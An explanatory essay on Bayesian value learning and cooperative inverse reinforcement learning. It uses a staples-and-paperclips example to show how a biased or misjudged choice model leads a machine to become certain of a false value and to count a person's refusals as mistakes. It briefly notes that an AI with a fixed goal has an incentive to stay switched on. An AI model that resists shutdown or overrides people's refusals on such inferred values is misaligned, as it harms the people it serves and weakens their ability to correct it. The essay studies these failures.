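# Learning a person's values from their choices, and how a machine can become certain of the wrong ones

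## How a machine infers values from choices

Value learning, also called reward learning, means inferring what a person wants from what they do. The machine starts with a range of possible values, each with a probability. It watches the person accept some options and refuse others, and after each choice it shifts probability towards the values that would have made that choice likely. Economists have estimated preferences from choices in much this way since the 1970s. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000, partly to give robots goals that nobody can write down in full. AI safety researchers are also interested because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, and to stop when they object. The inference depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, watching more choices can make the machine more certain of a value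 the person does not hold, and it will then treat the person's refusals as errors.

### Utility and exchange rates

Economists and philosophers summarise what a person wants with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a finite set of options has such a function exactly when the person's ranking is complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A). The numbers only show how options compare with each other, so we can't say how much someone values a paperclip without saying what she would give up for it.

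A person who would give at most three staples for a paperclip has an exchange rate of three staples per paperclip. Economists often work with two goods in this way and use one of them, the numeraire, as the unit for everything else; it is usually money, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. Here the numeraire is staples. An exchange rate is about the simplest value a machine could learn, because it is a single number and her response to any offer gives evidence about it. If her true rate is v and the machine offers her one paperclip for p staples, accepting gains her v − p staples' worth and refusing gains her nothing.

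Here v is fixed, but real exchange rates change with what people own. Someone with a drawer full of paperclips, for example, will pay less for the next one. Some people may also have no settled rate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look error-prone to a machine, since she may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

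### Why learn the value at all

In the staples example, a designer could ask for the number and type it in, but most tasks are harder to specify. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). It is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade off different aims, though competent drivers make these trade-offs all the time.

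Small errors in the numbers can also have very bad results once a machine optimises them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. They also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

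In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a design in response to this worry. Rohin Shah's summary of the book lists its three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. On this view, the uncertainty is useful because a machine that might have the goal wrong has a reason to let people correct it. A machine with a definite goal has an incentive to stay switched on, since it cannot achieve the goal otherwise.

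### The prior, the choice model and Bayes' rule

To form a belief about v from behaviour, the machine needs a prior, which gives a probability for each hypothesis θ about the exchange rate before any evidence comes in. It also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with rate θ is to accept a given offer. After observing a choice, the machine applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that choice under the hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next offer.

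Nearly everything depends on the choice model. Suppose the machine assumed that people never slip. A person with v = 3 who absent-mindedly refused a paperclip at two staples would then eliminate every rate above two, the true one included, and no later evidence could bring it back. Researchers therefore assume that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational: they choose the better option more often than not, and err less often when more is at stake. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write this as a rule that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). An offer has two options, accepting (reward θ − p) and refusing (reward 0), so

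P(accept | θ) = exp(β(θ − p)) / (exp(β(θ − p)) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(θ − p))).

When the offer exactly matches the person's rate, she is as likely to accept as to refuse. With β = 1, she accepts 73% of trades that gain her one staple, 88% of those that gain her two and 95% of those that gain her three. She also accepts 27% of trades that lose her one staple.

β is the rationality coefficient, and a higher β means fewer errors. At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit she always takes the better one. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the unit of value, because doubling β has the same effect on her choices as doubling every gain and loss. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use one fixed β for all feedback. The value chosen for β matters, and *The Effect of Modeling Human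 Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it is particularly harmful.

Jeon and Milli's paper derives this curve from the assumption that a person is content to come within some margin of the best reward on average. The curve is the maximum-entropy distribution for such a person, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a second justification, that people must spend energy to find out which option is best, but argues that inferring human values accurately will need richer models than this one.

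Economists reached the same formula from a different starting point. In their discrete-choice models, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see all her reasons. Perhaps she has a letter to clip together this afternoon. If those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), her choices look random to the observer and have exactly the probabilities above, with the spread of the hidden reasons in place of 1/β. The observer therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether an unexpected refusal was a slip or had a good reason behind it. Daniel McFadden worked out the formula for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these models with the machine-learning work.

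### One update

Suppose the machine considers three hypotheses: that a paperclip is worth one, two or three staples to the person. It gives each a prior probability of one third and sets β = 1. It then offers her a paperclip for two staples, and she accepts.

| θ | Prior | P(accept) at p = 2 | Prior × P(accept) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
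| 3 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.487 |

The products sum to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The machine's average estimate has risen from 2 staples to about 2.31. It has not ruled out θ = 1, because under the choice model a person with that rate would still accept this offer about a quarter of the time. If she now refuses the same offer, the posterior puts 39% on two staples and about 31% each on one and three staples, which is reasonable for someone who has both accepted and refused at that price.

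The assumed β determines how much one choice changes the machine's estimate. The same acceptance would have cut the probability of θ = 1 to less than half a per cent with β = 5, and left it unchanged with β = 0.

A little noise in a person's choices helps the machine infer her values. A perfect chooser accepts every offer at two staples whether her rate is 2.5 or 3, so the machine cannot tell from those offers which rate is hers. A noisy chooser with β = 1 accepts 62% of them if her rate is 2.5 and 73% if it is 3, so the machine can estimate her rate from how often she accepts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a robot that learns from demonstrations on a grid. The robot did best when it expected an intermediate amount of noise, and worse when it expected either random or perfect behaviour.

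### From single offers to whole behaviours

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this kind of inference to extended behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In IRL, the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified the central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and called it degeneracy. Their algorithms assumed that the behaviour was optimal and used rules of thumb to choose among the reward functions that fit it. Later versions added the noisy choice model and an explicit prior.

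Google researchers used the method to learn how travellers weigh time against things like hills and scenery, fitting a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the method's largest published real-world application.

Many things besides journeys can count as choices. Jeon and colleagues show that comparing options, demonstrating a task, shoving a robot's arm and even pressing its off switch all fit the same formula, provided the machine knows which options the person was choosing from and what each option implies about the robot's behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen the path it had taken so far, followed by stillness, over the path it was about to take. But often nobody states the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine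 that guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell's 2016 paper describes two flaws in learning a person's reward function by IRL and then acting on it. The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches someone in the mornings and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. The second, as Hadfield-Menell explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, is that IRL assumes the person does not know the robot is watching. People who do know will behave differently, often to be more informative.

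The paper's alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the first formal version of what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the human observes. Both know the prior over that parameter, and each sees the other's actions. The robot learns because it can't otherwise earn much of the shared reward, not because it has a separate goal of learning, and the human has an incentive to teach for the same reason.

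The paper's example involves paperclips and staples. A person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.96 staples. If she were acting in isolation, she would make two staples, which are worth 0.04 staples more to her than one of each. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 staples, while one that sees one of each will make 50 of each, which is worth about 98 staples to her. She should therefore give up the 0.04 to gain the 8. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between about 0.80 and 1.24 staples, while a person acting in isolation would do so only at exactly 1. A robot that assumed she was acting in isolation would misread her choice, even though she made it to help the robot.

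Once no more evidence is coming and the robot has to act on what it has learned, it does best in this game to treat the average of its posterior as the truth. After the single accepted offer above, a robot trading on the person's behalf would give 2.25 staples for a paperclip but refuse to give 2.5.

Assistance games make the strong assumptions that there is one human, that she knows her own reward, and that this reward never changes. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the real situation involves many people and changing rewards. He said that he regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and that building today's systems as solutions to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.

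### The hope and its two conditions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by answering Wiener. They write that designers should put no specific purpose into the machine and should instead build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". They offer this as an aim and do not prove it.

There is good reason to expect this in simple cases. Suppose the person's true rate is three staples, the true β is 1, and the machine offers her a paperclip for two staples a hundred times. She will accept about 73 times, and 73 acceptances with 27 refusals multiply the odds of θ = 3 against θ = 2 by about 59,000. Her slips don't prevent the machine from learning her rate, because the model predicts how many there will be.

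The argument holds only if the machine gave the true value some probability at the start. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the person does. According to Rohin Shah's summary, Russell proposes that the machine should never give any hypothesis zero probability, and should bring in more complicated hypotheses as the simple ones fail. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation.

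Inferring values correctly also requires the right choice model, which is the harder condition to meet. Shah writes that a model relating human preferences to human behaviour sounds extremely hard to get completely right. He finds it plausible that an uncertain machine would let people correct the model's mistakes as they come up, but it is not obvious to him that this is enough. Some errors in people's choices are noise, which averages out over many choices. Others are biases, which lean the same way each time. The noisily rational model has a parameter for noise but none for bias, so it is wrong about anyone with even a slight bias.

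## A slightly biased person and one exchange rate

Suppose a paperclip is worth exactly ten staples to a person, so v = 10. A machine repeatedly offers her one paperclip for 10.5 staples, and she loses half a staple's worth each time she accepts. The machine has narrowed her rate to two possibilities, θ = 10 and θ = 11, and gives each a probability of one half. If her rate were 11, she would gain half a staple's worth from each trade. The machine uses the noisily rational choice model with β = 1.

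The paperclips and staples come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but the trade offers and the bias are additions. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

### An unbiased person

If the person has no bias and errs exactly as often as β = 1 implies, she accepts each offer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(10 − 10.5))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.378,

so she accepts about 38 offers in 100 and refuses about 62.

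The machine compares this record with its two hypotheses. A person with θ = 10 would accept with probability 0.378, and a person with θ = 11 would accept with probability 0.622. The ratio of the second probability to the first is e^0.5, or about 1.65, so each acceptance multiplies the odds of θ = 11 against θ = 10 by this ratio, and each refusal divides them by it. After A acceptances and R refusals, the odds are e^((A − R)/2).

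With 38 acceptances and 62 refusals, the odds are e^12, or about 163,000 to 1, in favour of θ = 10. The machine is almost certain of the right value, even though the person slipped 38 times.

### A slight lean towards accepting

Now give the same person a bias of b = 1. She treats every offer as if it were one staple better than it is, perhaps because she finds it awkward to say no. A paperclip is still worth ten staples to her, but she now accepts with probability

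1 / (1 + exp(−(v + b − p))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.622.

She accepts about 62 offers in 100 and refuses about 38. The same formula for the odds now gives e^12, or about 163,000 to 1, in favour of θ = 11, so the machine is now just as certain of the false value as it was of the true one.

The machine can't tell from how well its model fits whether the person is biased, because a person with v = 10 and b = 1 accepts each offer with the same probability as an unbiased person with v = 11. The model predicted about 62 acceptances for someone with a rate of 11, and the person accepted 62.

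The machine ends up favouring the true value in fewer than one run in a hundred. The number of acceptances varies between runs of a hundred offers, but in about 95% of runs it falls between 53 and 71. At 53 acceptances the odds for the false value are about 20 to 1, and at 71 they are over a billion to 1.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on assistance games, warns of a similar problem. If a person mistakenly approves a plan with subtly harmful consequences, a machine that assumes she is rational will form false beliefs about her values and act on them. The machine in the staples example doesn't assume she is perfectly rational, since it allows for 38 mistakes in every hundred offers. It goes wrong because it assumes that, when the stakes are equal, she is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction, when in fact she makes one kind more often.

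### How a refusal becomes an error

Each of the 38 refusals counts against θ = 11, and the refusals alone would give odds of e^19, or about 178 million to 1, in favour of the true value. But the 62 acceptances alone would give odds of e^31, or about 29 trillion to 1, in favour of the false value. The machine multiplies all the evidence together, so the acceptances outweigh the refusals.

The machine then reinterprets her choices. If her rate is 11, paying 10.5 staples for a paperclip is a good trade, so the machine counts her acceptances as sound choices and her refusals as mistakes. The reverse is true, so it has labelled all one hundred choices wrongly. It counts 38 mistakes, which is the number its model predicts, so the count gives it no reason for concern.

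We can also calculate, at each stage, the probability the machine would assign to one more refusal being an error. The refusal would divide the odds for θ = 11 by 1.65. The updated probability of θ = 11 is also the probability that the refusal was an error, because refusing is an error exactly when the trade is good for her.

| Offers so far | Accepted / refused | Odds of θ = 11 against θ = 10 | Probability that the next refusal is an error |
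|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 to 1 | 38% |
| 10 | 6 / 4 | 2.7 to 1 | 62% |
| 20 | 12 / 8 | 7.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 50 | 31 / 19 | 403 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 62 / 38 | 163,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

At the start, the machine gives a refusal a better than even chance of being right. After ten offers it puts that chance below half, and after a hundred it is almost certain that any refusal is a mistake. The person hasn't changed, and her refusals are as sensible as before.

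She could still bring the machine's odds back to even, but after the hundredth offer she would have to refuse 24 times in a row. After a thousand offers, she would have to refuse about 240 times in a row. A person who accepts 62% of these offers will practically never refuse 24 in a row by chance, so she would have to notice what was happening and refuse on purpose.

### Why the rate of 10.5 matters

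The example depends on the machine offering a rate between 10 and 11. An unbiased person accepts most offers below 10 staples and refuses most offers above 10. The biased person switches at 11 instead, so her bias turns a majority of refusals into a majority of acceptances only between those two rates. The table shows what happens if the machine makes a hundred offers at each of three rates.

| Rate offered (p) | Unbiased person accepts | Biased person accepts | Odds for θ = 11 after 100 offers to the biased person | Is the trade good for her if θ = 10? | Is it good if θ = 11? |
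|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 62% | 82% | 10,600 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 10.5 | 38% | 62% | 163,000 to 1 | No | Yes |
| 11.5 | 18% | 38% | 46,000 to 1 | No | No |

The machine comes to believe the false value at all three rates. At 11.5 staples she refuses 62 offers in 100, but the machine still becomes almost certain that a paperclip is worth 11 staples to her. An unbiased person who valued a paperclip at 11 staples would also have accepted 38 of those offers, while one who valued it at 10 would have accepted only 18.

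The false belief changes what the machine does only at rates between 10 and 11 staples, where it would make trades that leave her worse off. At 9.5 staples the trade is good for her under either hypothesis, and at 11.5 it is bad under either, so the machine would decide correctly for her even though it has her value wrong.

The result doesn't depend on the machine having just two hypotheses. If it considers every possible rate, the one that best fits its record is

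θ = p + (1/β) × ln(A/R).

For 62 acceptances and 38 refusals at 10.5 staples, this gives 10.5 + 0.49 = 10.99. The standard error falls from about 0.2 staples after a hundred offers to about 0.02 after ten thousand, so the machine's estimate approaches 11 and it assigns less and less probability to 10.

A slight bias does no harm, though, if the hypotheses are far apart. Suppose the machine only has to decide whether her rate is 10 or 15, and it offers her paperclips at 12.5 staples each. The bias raises her acceptances from about 8 in 100 to about 18, but a person with a rate of 15 would accept about 92, so the machine correctly becomes almost certain that her rate is 10. A bias of one staple matters when the machine has to estimate her rate to within about a staple.

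The damage in this example is also limited. A machine that believes θ = 11 will trade up to 11 staples for a paperclip, so it wastes at most one staple on each, a tenth of what the paperclip is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that learning from ordinary behaviour relies on people doing roughly what they want, and that their mistakes can depend on how bad the results would be. He said that this gives some bounds, at least in theory, on how badly the machine can do. There are no such bounds if the person communicates her values through an arbitrary code and the machine decodes it wrongly.

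Still, the losses add up, and the machine that learned from her choices does worse for her than she did. If it buys a hundred paperclips for her at 10.5 staples each, she loses 50 staples' worth. When she answered the offers herself, she lost about 31, because her 38 refusals stopped some of the bad trades.

### Leanings in real people

In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, called the noisily rational model "completely wrong" as a description of people but said it can be useful. The question here is whether people's errors lean one way, as b does.

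Some survey respondents choose the positive answer more often than their real opinions warrant, particularly when they are in doubt. Survey researchers have long known of this tendency, which they call acquiescence bias or yea-saying. It affects yes-or-no, true-or-false and agree-or-disagree questions, and a trade offer is a yes-or-no question.

The bias in the staples example also has the most effect when the person is in doubt. When she is offered a paperclip for exactly ten staples, and has no reason to prefer either answer, a bias of one staple raises her chance of accepting from 50% to 73%. At five staples, the chance rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%, and at fifteen, from 0.7% to 1.8%. A machine that mostly asked about obvious trades would see almost no sign of the bias, but it would also learn little about her exact rate, because that information comes mainly from close calls.

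Answers can also shift in a consistent direction because of the wording of a question, the manner of the person asking, or the respondent's wish to be a good participant or give a socially acceptable answer. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and interviews, where people usually give up nothing by saying yes. Someone who has to hand over staples has more reason to think before she agrees, so we can't infer the size of b in a real trade from the survey results.

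People can also lean towards refusing. They often want more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a gap economists call the endowment effect. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, attributes this to people judging options as gains or losses from their current position and giving losses more weight than equal gains.

The textbook section *9.1 Preferences and Utility* illustrates this with two people, Andy and Bobbie, and two jobs. One job pays $10,000 more, and the other has an extra day of holiday every month. Both are indifferent between the jobs, so they toss a coin. Andy gets the money and Bobbie gets the holidays. The company then offers each of them $500 to swap. Utility theory predicts that they will, since they value the jobs equally and would gain $500. Prospect theory predicts that they won't, because Andy now thinks about losing $10,000 and Bobbie thinks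 about losing twelve days off. The jobs are a thought experiment, but the textbook reports that the empirical evidence favours prospect theory as a predictor of human decisions.

Loss aversion of just over 5% is enough to produce these refusals, because the extra $500 then doesn't make up for the loss. A machine that didn't account for loss aversion would draw opposite conclusions about two people who value holidays identically. It would infer that a day off is worth less than about $792 to Andy, because he turned down twelve days and $500 to keep $10,000, and more than $875 to Bobbie, because she turned down $10,500 to keep twelve days. The true figure for both is about $833.

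The same thing can happen with paperclips. Suppose the person's rate is still 10, but she is reluctant to give up whatever she has, so b = −1 when she trades away staples. The machine offers her paperclips for 9.5 staples each, which is a good trade for her. She accepts only 38 times in 100, and the machine becomes certain that her rate is 9. It then stops offering trades that would benefit her, and it treats the 38 trades she accepted as mistakes. If the machine had been buying paperclips from her, the same reluctance would have made her want 11 staples for each, and the machine would have concluded that her rate was 11.

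*9.1 Preferences and Utility* also cautions that a theory that matches human choices better isn't necessarily the best one for an artificial agent. A machine might use prospect theory to predict that Andy will refuse the swap without using it to decide what is good for him. The machine in the staples example lacks a good prediction of how the person will err.

Some biases fade with experience. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a later model, from a paper led by Lawrence Chan, in which the person doesn't know her own reward at the start and learns it by trying things. Someone from a society without tea or coffee may pick either one the first time, and it would be a mistake to assume she has picked what she wants. Likewise, someone who has never used paperclips might guess they are worth 11 staples and later find out they are worth 10. Suppose she accepts 62 of the first hundred offers and 38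 of the second hundred. The odds rise to 163,000 to 1 for the false value after the first hundred and return to even after the second. A third hundred like the second makes them 163,000 to 1 for the true value. More evidence corrects this mistake because the person's behaviour changes, but it wouldn't correct a mistake caused by a lasting bias.

### Expecting too many wrongful refusals

The machine can also reach a false value when the person has no bias. Suppose its designer has often seen people turn down useful things out of wariness, so she tells the machine that people wrongly refuse 40% of good trades but wrongly accept only 5% of bad ones. The machine again offers a paperclip for 10.5 staples to find out whether the trade is good (θ = 11) or bad (θ = 10). The person's true rate is 10. The person refuses 70 offers in 100, as an unbiased person with a β of about 1.7 would.

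| | If the trade is good | If the trade is bad | Effect on the odds that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 60% | 5% | multiplied by 12 |
| She refuses | 40% | 95% | divided by 2.375 |

Thirty acceptances multiply the odds by 12^30, and seventy refusals divide them by 2.375^70. The odds that she wants the trade are then about 1.2 million to 1, even though she refused it more than twice as often as she accepted it.

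This happens because the machine gives an acceptance nearly three times the weight of a refusal. Its model assumes that people hardly ever accept bad trades but refuse good ones almost half the time. An acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a trade is good, while a refusal is only weak evidence that it is bad.

To find the tipping point, let f be the fraction of offers she accepts. The evidence balances when

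f × ln 12 = (1 − f) × ln 2.375,

which gives f = 0.865 / (2.485 + 0.865) ≈ 0.258, or about 26%. With 25 acceptances in 100, the odds are about 16 to 1 that the trade is bad. With 26, they are nearly 2 to 1 that it is good. The unbiased person from the first case, who accepts 38 offers in 100, is well over the line, so this machine would be certain that she wants a trade she is right to refuse. An unbiased person would need a β above 2.1 for the machine to read her correctly.

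The conclusion is very sensitive to the error rate the designer picks. The next table varies the assumed rate of wrongful refusals, keeping wrongful acceptances at 5% and the person's record at 30 acceptances and 70 refusals.

| Assumed share of good trades wrongly refused | Acceptances needed to tip the machine | Odds after 30 acceptances and 70 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | over 10^50 to 1 that the trade is bad |
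| 10% | 44% | over 10^30 to 1 that the trade is bad |
| 20% | 36% | about 176 billion to 1 that the trade is bad |
| 30% | 30.4% | about 4.6 to 1 that the trade is bad |
| 40% | 26% | about 1.2 million to 1 that the trade is good |

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* uses 10% as its example of how often a person might mistakenly reject a good plan. At that rate, the machine here would easily get the right answer. But between 20% and 40%, it goes from near certainty that the trade is bad to near certainty that it is good, on the same evidence. A designer who had to guess the rate could easily be wrong by that much.

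A lopsided error model can work if it is accurate. If this person really did refuse 40% of good trades and accept 5% of bad ones, she would accept about 60 of every 100 good offers and about 5 of every 100 bad ones, so the machine could easily tell which kind it was making. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes the general point that a person's irrationality is mostly not a problem as long as the machine knows exactly how she is irrational.

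Here the error model is wrong, but a designer could see from the raw counts that something was off. The model predicts 60 acceptances if the trade is good and 5 if it is bad. She accepted 30 times, which is far outside what chance would produce under either hypothesis. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the machine picks the one that fits less badly and reports high confidence in it. The counts from the person who leans towards accepting would not have revealed the error, because they would have matched one of the model's predictions.

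### Getting the noise level wrong

So far the machine has been wrong about which way people err, but it can also be wrong about how much they err. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the designer of a system like this doesn't really know β and has to guess it. β also varies between situations. He gave the example of someone who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car and chooses badly until she has worked out what is going on. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that people judge long, complicated plans much less accurately than single actions, which would mean that β falls as the machine's proposals get longer.

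Take the unbiased person again, with v = 10 and a true β of 1, and suppose the machine assumes β = 0.25. It expects her choices to be much noisier than they are. It offers her paperclips at 10.5 staples and nothing else, she accepts 38%, and it looks for the rate at which its own model would predict 38%. That requires

0.25 × (θ − 10.5) = 1 × (10 − 10.5),

so θ = 10.5 − 2 = 8.5. The machine sees her refuse 62% of the time and reasons that such a noisy chooser would need a much stronger motive to be so consistent. It concludes that the trade must cost her two staples' worth when it costs her half of one. More offers at 10.5 will only make it surer of 8.5.

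In general the estimate is

θ = p + (true β / assumed β) × (v − p),

so the machine takes the distance between the offered rate and her true rate and stretches it. Here it stretches it fourfold. If the machine assumes too high a β, the distance shrinks instead. With an assumed β of 4, the estimate is 10.375, closer to the offered rate than it should be. That is a smaller error than the one at β = 0.25, where the estimate was off by 1.5.

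*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* warned most strongly against overestimating β, and a high β does harm here too. With a higher β, the machine treats mistakes as rarer, so it becomes certain faster, whether or not it is right. If it goes back to comparing θ = 10 with θ = 11 for the person who leans towards accepting, the odds for the false value reach about 20 to 1 with an assumed β of 0.25, 163,000 to 1 with β = 1, and about 7 × 10^20 to 1 with β = 4.

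A wrong noise level is easier to deal with than a bias, because the machine can vary its offers. If it had offered the unbiased person 9.5 staples each time, she would have accepted 62% of the offers. With an assumed β of 0.25, the machine would then have settled on 11.5 staples, which is 1.5 above the correct value of 10, while its earlier answer of 8.5 was 1.5 below. If it makes half of its offers at 9.5 and half at 10.5, the two errors cancel and it settles on 10.

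They cancel completely only when the offers are balanced around her true rate. With half of the offers at 9 and half at 10.5, the machine settles on about 10.6, which is still much better than 8.5. The machine can balance the offers without knowing her rate in advance, by asking for half a staple more after each acceptance and half a staple less after each refusal. The offers will then hover around the rate at which she accepts half the time, and for an unbiased person that is her true rate, however noisy her choices are. Offers at several rates also show how quickly her acceptances fall as the rate rises, so the machine can estimate β instead of assuming it.

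The same procedure doesn't help with the biased person. She accepts half of the offers at 11 staples, so the machine's offers stay near 11. Her acceptance rate falls from 82% at 9.5 staples to 62% at 10.5 and 38% at 11.5, exactly as the noisily rational model predicts for β = 1 and θ = 11. The machine estimates her noise level correctly but still gets her value wrong. To discover the error, it would have to try a different kind of offer, such as buying paperclips from her.

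## Why more evidence makes the wrong belief firmer

In the staples example, the machine's odds in favour of a false value reached 163,000 to 1 after a hundred offers, and more offers would have raised them. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when the model is wrong, the posterior under Bayes' rule still concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to the data. That hypothesis can be false even if the true value is among those the machine is considering.

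### The closest hypothesis wins

Berk's theorem measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let q(y) be the real probability that the person makes choice y, and let p_θ(y) be the probability that hypothesis θ gives to that choice. The divergence is

KL(q‖p_θ) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p_θ(y)),

where the sum runs over all the choices she could make. It is zero if the hypothesis predicts her choices exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

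The divergence depends on which distribution is the real one, so it isn't an ordinary distance. If she really accepts half of the offers and a hypothesis predicts 90%, the divergence is 0.51 nats. If she accepts 90% and the hypothesis predicts half, it is 0.37 nats. The largest contributions come from choices she makes that are unlikely under the hypothesis, and the divergence is infinite if she ever makes a choice that is impossible under it.

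The biased person accepts 62.2% of offers at 10.5 staples. Under θ = 11 the model predicts 62.2%, so the divergence is zero. Under θ = 10 it predicts 37.8%, so the divergence is

0.622 × ln(0.622/0.378) + 0.378 × ln(0.378/0.622) ≈ 0.311 − 0.189 = 0.122 nats.

To see why this number controls the machine's belief, take the logarithm of Bayes' rule. After n offers, the log odds of θ = 11 against θ = 10 are the prior log odds plus one term, ln(p₁₁(y)/p₁₀(y)), for each choice she has made. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under the real probabilities, which is

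Σ q(y) × ln(p₁₁(y)/p₁₀(y)) = KL(q‖p₁₀) − KL(q‖p₁₁) = 0.122 − 0.

The log odds therefore drift towards the false value by about 0.12 nats per offer. After a hundred offers the drift is about 12 nats, and e^12 is about 163,000, which matches the figure calculated directly from the counts.

The odds depend only on the difference between the two divergences. When the designer expected too many wrongful refusals, both hypotheses predicted badly. Their divergences were 0.18 and 0.32 nats, and the difference of 0.14 produced the odds of 1.2 million to 1.

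*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a version of the theorem that includes how fast the probabilities change. It assumes independent observations, a bounded range of hypotheses, predictions that vary smoothly with θ, and a prior that gives some probability to every part of the range. Then the probability of any closed set of hypotheses that excludes the best-fitting ones falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between the smallest divergence inside the set and the smallest divergence overall. Suppose the machine considers every exchange rate in some range. Among exchange rates of 10.5 staples or less, 10.5 fits the biased person best, with a divergence of 0.030 nats. After a thousand offers, the probability of that set, which contains the truth, has fallen by a factor of roughly e^30.

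Switching to maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, doesn't avoid this, because Esponda and Pouzo note that it ends up at the same point. A richer set of hypotheses doesn't fix the problem by itself either. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe, and found that the posterior again concentrates near the points with the smallest divergence.

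Inverse reinforcement learning often explicitly looks for a reward that minimises the divergence between predicted and observed behaviour, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes. The paper also points out that the noisily rational model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The fit can therefore be perfect even when the person doesn't choose the way the model assumes. The method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be that person's.

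### The prior and the width of the posterior

The machine in the staples example initially gave the true value a probability of one half, and a higher starting probability would only have delayed the result. Starting odds of a million to one in favour of the true value are equivalent to 13.8 nats of evidence. The biased person's choices provide 0.122 nats of evidence against the true value per offer, so they would cancel those odds after about 113 offers. They would cancel odds of a billion to one after about 169.

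The machine needs a hypothesis that pairs the right prediction of her choices with the right value. Because θ = 11 predicts her choices exactly, the machine's model of offers at 10.5 isn't misspecified by the usual statistical definition, which concerns only predictions. The theorem holds, and the machine learns the real acceptance rate. The mistake is to treat that rate as a measure of what paperclips are worth to her.

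The width of the posterior doesn't reveal the mistake. The next table assumes that the machine starts with a weak prior over all rates and receives a typical run of answers at 10.5 staples. The intervals are approximate.

| Offers | Range that holds 95% of the machine's probability | Does it include 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 to 12.3 | Yes |
| 100 | 10.6 to 11.4 | No |
| 1,000 | 10.87 to 11.13 | No |
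| 10,000 | 10.96 to 11.04 | No |

The answers of an unbiased person with a rate of 10 would produce ranges of the same widths, centred on 10. The width depends on how many offers the machine has made and how informative each answer is under its model. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. After ten offers the machine was unsure and its range included the true rate, but after about 17 the range typically excludes it.

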